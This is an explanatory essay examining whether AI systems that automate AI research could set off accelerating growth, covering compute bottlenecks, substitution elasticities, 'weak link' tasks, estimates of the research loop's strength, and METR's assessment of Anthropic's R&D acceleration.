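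Distinguishing acceleration from steady growth is easier, but it still takes time. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see. This observer knows when each improvement happens, the initial pace and exactly how much acceleration to look for, which is far more than real observers know. If each improvement makes software 10% better and λ−β is 0.39, their formula gives about 29 improvements for a 5% chance of error. By then, software would be about 16 times as good as at the start.

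The choice of measure can also produce an infinite value that means very little. Suppose a system's error rate on a set of tasks falls steadily to zero over a year. Its average time between errors then becomes infinite, but only because it has stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord thinks the widely used time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the same weakness. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A system could have an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

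*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) nevertheless uses the time horizon to measure capability, which it models separately from efficiency. This is a step towards the model of an actual intelligence explosion that Ord said was missing. In Tadepalli's model, the slower of the two kinds of improvement sets the pace, so an explosion requires both to be fast enough. Rapid growth in the number of AI researchers would not be enough if each one's abilities improved slowly.

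Ord thinks AI systems that improve AI systems probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to the summary of an interview by Wiblin (2026). His theorem alone doesn't support that forecast, because it rules out only infinite growth.

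## What could hold the AI research loop back?

AI systems that do research need computer chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas by training trial models. The equation for automated AI research includes only the chips they run on. If more efficient software doubled the number of these AI researchers, each would have half as many chips for experiments.

Computing power for experiments would be a bottleneck if extra researchers could do little without it. Training runs, human judgement and data could hold the loop back in the same way.

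### A hundred times the researchers with the same chips

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. Research effort R then depends on experimental compute E and research labour L:

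R = (sEᵃ + (1−s)Lᵃ)^(1/a), where a = 1 − 1/σ

E and L both start at 1, and s is compute's share of research spending at that point. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^s × L^(1−s). The table shows the factor by which research effort increases if labour grows, compute stays fixed and s is one half.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |
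| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If labour can easily substitute for other research inputs, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 35-fold, perhaps because the extra researchers design better experiments and test only the best ideas. When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, the same increase in labour less than doubles research effort.

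The ceiling also depends on the share of the budget spent on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training AI models. If compute made up the other two-thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would fall from 2 to 1.5.

A ceiling can be so high that it doesn't matter for a long time. Results for σ = 1 and σ = 0.9 are similar at first, although only σ = 0.9 has a ceiling. The ceilings also hold only if nobody adds chips, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Even with σ at 0, research effort could grow as fast as experimental compute.

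### What AI companies' choices show about substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ changes the condition for runaway growth when compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, growth still accelerates whenever λ/β is above 1. If σ equals 1, λ/β must exceed 1/(1−s), which is 2 when compute has half the budget. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and growth can run away only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then also set off an explosion.

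They then tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research, which gave them 27 observations. Wages rose relative to the price of computing power over this period. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, it must be easy to substitute one for the other.

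Their first method compares employees with the raw amount of research compute and puts σ at 2.58. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee.

The second method counts experiments. As leading models grow, a realistic test of a new idea may need a larger trial model, so the same chips can run fewer tests. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research compute by the compute used to train leading models, and estimate σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

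The two methods give opposite results because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute got cheaper, companies seem to have switched to the cheaper input, which suggests that substitution is easy. If the price of experiments rose faster than wages, companies spent more on experiments despite the price, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

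| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar to their main results. But in the last row, the first method gives a value slightly below 1, and a value below 1 means that research effort has a ceiling. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be on either side of 1.

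The second method has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the data can't show whether companies run fewer when experiments become more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that puts 90% of research and development compute in experiments and 10% in final training runs, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of training.

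AI researchers might also learn to get more from small experiments. If they could predict a large model's performance from a trial a thousandth of its size, they could run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one full-size test. A one-time gain like this would leave the condition for runaway growth unchanged. But if AI systems kept getting better at learning from small trials, the number of useful experiments could keep growing on the same chips. Whether they can do this probably matters more than anything in the spending data, which cover years when Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research.

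Past data may also be a poor guide to the effects of a hundredfold increase in labour. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses one fixed number for how well AI and human labour substitute for each other, but according to its documentation, the real pattern is probably more complex and changes over time. Substitution could get easier as companies reorganise around cheap AI labour, or harder once AI researchers have run out of ways to save on experiments.

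Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the substitution between labour and compute directly, by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### Improvements that need larger training runs

Fixed computing power could also limit what better software achieves. The training efficiency of language models improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, according to an influential estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of that improvement in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

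In one study, researchers removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed for training. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computing power. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times they would get by multiplying the separate gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes they didn't test still left the total gain below 100-fold.

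The missing gains seem to appear only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The total below comes from extending this trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, rather than of the very best ones.

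| Improvement | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with computing power and account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. In small training runs, that total might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in computer hardware over a decade.

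This weakens the case for a loop that runs on software alone. A single invention, the Transformer, kept adding to measured progress for years because companies kept training larger models. If computing power stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too, no matter how many AI researchers were working. Estimates of λ/β that attribute all past progress to research are therefore probably too high for a loop with fixed compute. New methods would also be harder to find, because some of the best ones may look unimpressive in small trials.

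The measured rate of progress even depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger Transformers with an added feature that always halves the computing power they need. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, their efficiency doubles once and then stops growing, but compared with an LSTM, it appears to grow by about 63% a year.

These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while leading models in 2023 had many billions. The total is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. The LSTM might do better with more careful tuning. The study does not cover the reasoning models introduced after 2023 or improvements in how AI systems use tools.

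Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to explain the problem:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 adds nothing until T also grows. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000.

They also reply that companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because these companies expected to keep buying more chips. If chips were scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. The slow progress at small scale might then reflect a lack of effort. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a large effort would produce gains as big as those from the Transformer.

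### The tasks AI can't yet do

Even with plenty of compute, tasks that still need people could hold the loop back. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI learns to do 90 hours of that work a hundred times as fast. The project now takes 10.9 hours, 10 of them spent on the work people still do. Research is about nine times as fast, but even infinitely fast AI could make it only ten times as fast.

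*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies an idea from the economist William Baumol to AI. Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to become a smaller part of the economy because their products get cheaper and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices. Spending then shifts towards things that are essential but hard to improve.

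In one example, Aghion and colleagues assume that a fixed share of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. Machines eventually do almost everything, yet the economy grows at a steady rate and about two-thirds of income still goes to workers. The same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

Charles Jones has since developed this into a theory of "weak links", tasks that limit the whole process if done badly. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reports that machines' productivity at individual tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk on the paper.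 Yet growth didn't explode, because other tasks held it back.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that Jones and Tonetti projected only 4% more output by 2040, with explosive growth perhaps visible after 2100. Those figures come from a preliminary version and describe the whole economy. AI research involves far less physical work, so its weak links might disappear sooner.

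Partial automation can still bring large gains. Tadepalli gives a formula for the most that research output can rise with unlimited AI labour:

ceiling = (share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

In this formula, σ measures how well one research task can replace another. If tasks can't replace one another at all, automating 90% of them allows up to 10 times as much research, and automating 99% allows up to 100 times as much. With σ at 0.5, the limits rise to 100 times and 10,000 times. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, notes that partial automation could bring a very large one-time rise in output without permanently faster growth.

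Permanent acceleration is possible if the human share of research tasks keeps shrinking fast enough. Aghion and colleagues assume that the pace of automation doesn't depend on the economy. In Tadepalli's model, better AI automates more tasks, which speeds up the development of better AI, so research can keep accelerating even though AI never takes over every task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research and development, describes another model with the same result. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks.

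The AI research loop requires more efficient AI software as well as more automation, because automation alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more tasks. If the chips can run 1,000 AI workers, raising the number of automated tasks from 100 to 200 cuts the number of workers per task from ten to five.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some parts of AI development much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve limit the whole. In their example, training a model requires two processes, and the computing power each needs adds to the total:

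1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 1 and AI improves only A₂.

| A₂ | Total computing power needed | Overall efficiency compared with the start | Overall gain from a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 0.06% |
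| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 0% |

The last column shows one of the elasticities whose product is the strength of the loop. As this elasticity falls towards zero, so does the loop's strength, even if AI keeps getting better at improving the second process.

The spurt lasts much longer if the process that AI can improve uses most of the computing power. If that process starts out using 99% of it, six doublings of its efficiency raise overall efficiency 39-fold, and further doublings can't raise the total gain above 100-fold. A period of rapid acceleration therefore doesn't rule out a bottleneck later.

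A spurt can also end because a process reaches its own limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed.

AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster. Designing a new kind of model is harder to automate, because testing the design may take a large training run. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they estimated, on the same logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer alone. AI could therefore speed up thousands of small improvements without much speeding up the design of new kinds of model, the main source of past progress.

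Easy improvements can run out quickly, as they did in a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, so they are better evidence that easy improvements can run out than of how soon they would run out elsewhere.

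### Data and research judgement

AI models also need good training data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most progress credited to algorithms came from better data. Some of that progress may be hard to repeat, because developers can remove the worst text from a training set only once. Gundlach and colleagues describe a comparison in which one new dataset reportedly made training ten times as efficient, but most older web datasets differed from one another by a factor of three or less.

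A shortage of data might not stop the loop. Some researchers find that better algorithms mainly help models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious. AI systems can also help create practice problems for later models, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This is less helpful for skills that are hard to test, so a shortage of data could leave AI much better at some kinds of research than others.

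Research judgement, often called taste, may be one of those skills. Jones points out that computers can do standard calculations, such as inverting a matrix, extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI cuts the time needed for calculations and programming to almost nothing, choosing what to work on could take up most of the time that remains. Poor choices would also waste scarce computing power on experiments with little chance of success.

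The evidence that AI lacks judgement is mixed. In one study, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another found weaknesses in how AI chose and carried out research. Anthropic compared its Claude models with human researchers on decisions that arise in AI research. Its 2025 models made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the results suggest that judgement is improving too. Judgement would remain a bottleneck if AI became good at everyday decisions but not at choosing expensive, long-term projects, where researchers get few chances to learn from their mistakes.

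## How strong is the AI research loop today?

The AI research loop can sustain its own acceleration only if each gain in AI capability adds enough research to produce the next gain. Nobody has directly measured whether it does. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated from published figures that the loop was a little over half as strong as it would need to be. In November, outside researchers who had spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic reported that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both findings could be right, although they seem to conflict.

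### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests into one number so that researchers can compare models that were given different tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

A model trained with twice as much computing power scores about 4.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, since it makes the same chips go twice as far. To gain one point, developers therefore have to raise efficiency by about 15%. (Percentages per point assume continuous growth, like interest that compounds at every moment.)

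The strength of the loop also depends on how much research a 15% rise in efficiency takes. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and experimental computing power of AI companies. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives a λ/β of 1, so 15% more research effort eventually brings 15% more efficiency.

Now suppose that a model scoring one point higher lets a company do 15% more research. That research eventually brings another point, which brings 15% more research, and so on. If each point adds more than 15%, progress keeps speeding up even if the company never hires anyone or buys another chip. As a formula:

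loop strength = λ/β × (extra research effort per point) × 6.5

The 6.5 is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). If λ/β is 1, loop strength exceeds 1 when each point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how much research effort a point adds, so they made a rough calculation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If research effort quadrupled over 16 points, each point added ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

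### What would change the answer?

The fourfold gain is probably too high. It comes from a staff survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. It also describes people's productivity, and labour is only one input to research. If labour counted for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, quadrupling labour would multiply effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which works out at 3% a point.

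However, 9% is an average over at least 14 months. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 17% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns have been rising, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

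The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Its λ/β comes from dividing growth rates, the method that overstated the value almost threefold for the chess program Stockfish. Published estimates of how fast efficiency grows also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list several of these estimates, and the table shows what some of them would imply, assuming that research effort still triples each year.

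| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | λ/β | Extra research effort needed per point | Loop strength at 9% a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training stage, small runs | 0.37 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | Main training stage, largest runs | 0.83 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | Main training stage | 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% | 0.6 |
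| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

With the highest estimate, the loop is already above the threshold. With the lowest, it is nowhere near it.

The 6.5 figure is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly in large training runs. If an algorithmic improvement brought only half as many points when training runs stayed the same size, each point would have to add 31% to research effort.

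Company spending offers another way to estimate how much an index point adds to research effort. A company that minimises its costs will spend money on running AI researchers in proportion to what they contribute. If they take up a tenth of its research budget, 10% more of them would add about 1% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 2023 which imply that one index point has the same effect as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. At that share of the budget, a point would add only 1.5% to 3%. For a point to add 15%, the company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. The 2023 estimates combine studies that used different tasks and older models, and companies don't publish this share of their spending, so the method can't yet replace the staff survey, but it does give a reason to doubt that 9% is too low.

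### Automated work is not the same as a stronger loop

The strength of the loop depends on how much a better model would speed up research, but AI companies publish much more about how much work AI already does. Suppose AI has made one company's research four times as fast, but its next model adds no further speed. That company's loop has no strength, even though its research is fast. Another company's loop is above the threshold if each new point on the index speeds up research by another 20%, even if AI has so far made its research only 1.2 times as fast.

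Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which measures how much work AI does on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Anthropic rated its own research and development using Slack messages and other internal records. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude collaborated or led in over 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none.

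Even if the 26% of work Claude leads took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The rise from 1% to 26% in half a year is more informative than the level, because it suggests that recent models added more than earlier ones. But a company hands over the easiest work first, and some of what AI does may be work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main platform at any one time, but that number alone doesn't show how useful their work was.

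Counting code has the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day to its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how this affected research output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and used several standard economic models of how coding combines with a researcher's other work. All implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

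In a simple version of such a model, if coding has an elasticity of one third in a researcher's output, eight times as much code only doubles that output (8^(1/3) = 2). The true gain is smaller still if AI writes longer code to do the same job. More code also has to be reviewed, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to do that as fast as Claude produces it.

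OpenAI's best-known figure comes from July 2026, when it said that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share that grows a hundredfold must start at 1% or less, so this growth can't continue for long. The figure is still better evidence than a count of code, because OpenAI gave up other uses of scarce chips to run this AI. In the spending method above, a larger share for running AI means that each gain in capability adds more to research, so the loop was probably getting stronger. OpenAI didn't say what share it started from, so the announcement doesn't establish how strong the loop became.

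OpenAI also said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research became.

### Surveys and trials

Staff surveys at least cover productivity, but people are poor judges of it. In 2025, METR ran an experiment with experienced open-source programmers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up. Those tools are now long out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

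In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the broad answer categories, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

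METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, that would be 2% to 4% a point, at most half of what the Anthropic survey implies. The true figure for a leading company could be higher, because most of the people METR surveyed may have less access to the best models than Anthropic's staff do. It could be lower if they also exaggerated their gains.

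### Can AI do research on its own?

Tests of finished work don't rely on anyone's impression of their own speed. In one such test, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than finding one, because somebody has already chosen the question and shown that the method works.

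AI performance on harder tasks is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster. The same models often fail at complicated debugging. This pattern fits the expectation that AI helps most where results are easy to check.

Kirgis and colleagues came closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they fit the idea that poor research judgement still holds back the loop, since faster engineering is of limited use if experts reject the results.

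OpenAI has also tested its models on real research tasks from inside the company. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart of the results as showing little progress from one model to the next. If he is right, newer models may be adding less to research than their scores on standard tests suggest.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR looked at how fast the company's models were improving, so it didn't have to rely on what staff said about their own productivity. It also examined scores for unreleased models and records of computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

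METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the 1.9-fold speedup in progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If so, the other contributors to progress must together have sped up by more than 1.9 times. Suppose training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, a typical rate for the industry, and algorithmic efficiency had been growing threefold a year. The growth rate of efficiency would then have had to roughly triple for total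 progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called this guess very uncertain. Researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, and METR found that research advanced mainly through this help rather than through AI working alone. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had doubled, the loop would be above the threshold unless the newer model scored at least 4.5 points higher. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

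The estimate of 1.9 also depends on METR's method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

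METR adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period, and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. The loop could be much weaker for abilities that are harder to test.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much.

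### Had Anthropic already doubled its pace?

Anthropic had been more cautious in its August 2026 risk report, where it stated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This looked like good evidence against a strong loop because Anthropic had the best data.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was therefore literally consistent with the private figures, but METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

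The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. It matters mainly because it removes the strongest internal company evidence that progress had hardly sped up.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that released models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain that jump. The unreleased models that METR examined make a single jump less likely, and METR's finding about training compute counts against Todd's explanation.

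A new way of training models could also speed up progress without any feedback from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain a further speed-up after October 2025. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

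### Why a doubled pace doesn't settle the matter

A loop below the threshold still amplifies growth in staff and chips. With λ/β at 1, the calibration implies:

pace of progress = (pace without the loop) / (1 − loop strength)

A loop strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace of progress, and the calibrated value of 0.56 would make it about 2.3 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up METR found, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which a loop strength of 0.42 would eventually produce. METR's finding is therefore close to what Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies, even though that estimate puts the loop below the threshold.

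But a loop above the threshold would also double the pace of progress before raising it further. The formula applies to the pace once it has settled, which may take years, so a strength calculated from one year of faster progress could be too low. The pace would stop rising if the loop were below the threshold and nothing else changed, but would keep rising if the loop were above it.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. METR's plausible range for the speedup at Anthropic already extends to about three times, though its central estimate is well below that.

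Researchers could measure the strength of the loop directly by comparing similar research teams that have the same chips but use models of different capability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of this kind. They found no existing study that reports gains from AI in a form that could be used to calculate the loop's strength.

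## What would carry faster AI research into the whole economy?

A new growth mode is a change in how fast world output grows, so AI companies wouldn't create one just by improving their models twice as fast as they did in 2024. AI research doesn't itself produce food, clothing or housing. To start a new growth mode, better AI has to raise the output of farms, factories, hospitals and offices, and part of the extra output has to pay for more AI.

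### From better AI to more output and back

Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for chips. Companies use the chips to train larger models, test ideas and run AI researchers, all of which make AI more capable. A larger economy also generates more data for training.

Growth could in principle accelerate without better algorithms if a larger training run makes AI more useful and the extra output pays for a still larger run. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops like this one to be slower than the research loop. Somebody has to sell the AI's work, order the chips, and build the data centres and power stations.

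Those are capital goods, so the AI research loop connects here with the loop in which machines make machines. If AI and robots could do the building, more AI would lead to more factories, which would make more chips. Todd argues that without robots the growth of AI would eventually stall, because once everyone has a hundred AI experts checking every small decision, another chip earns less than it costs.

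### Two loops that are too weak alone

When several stocks feed one another, whether growth accelerates depends on the combined effect of the loops. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived the condition for acceleration in this case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their model economy has several research sectors. Progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research, but ideas get harder to find, which works against these gains.

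A made-up example with two stocks, algorithms and chips, shows how the condition works.

| Change | Effect on the yearly improvement in algorithms | Effect on the yearly addition to chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better algorithms | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| 1% more chips | +0.5% | +0.6% |

Algorithms alone have a loop strength of 0.7 and chips alone have 0.6, so growth in either would fade on its own. For example, if the number of chips were fixed, a tenfold improvement in algorithms would halve their growth rate.

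Now suppose that algorithms improve by 1% and the stock of chips grows by 0.8%. The yearly improvement in algorithms rises by 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.1%, and the yearly addition to chips rises by 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88%. Each percentage rise is 1.1 times that of the corresponding stock, so both growth rates go up.

1.1 is the table's largest eigenvalue, meaning the factor by which the table multiplies a particular mix of changes without altering its proportions. Here the mix is 1 to 0.8, and growth accelerates because the factor is above 1. In the long run, the stock of chips would grow about sixfold for every tenfold improvement in algorithms, and each such step would leave both growing about 23% faster.

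With two stocks, the condition reduces to comparing two products. The effect of algorithms on themselves falls short of 1 by 0.3, and that of chips by 0.4. These gaps multiply to 0.12. The two cross-effects, 0.5 and 0.4, multiply to 0.20. Growth accelerates because the second product is larger. If both cross-effects were only 0.3, their product would be 0.09, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.95, and growth would fade even though each stock still helped the other.

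Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches infinite size within six years. Even this small share of other research matters because it links software to the rest of the economy's technology, and the condition depends on such links.

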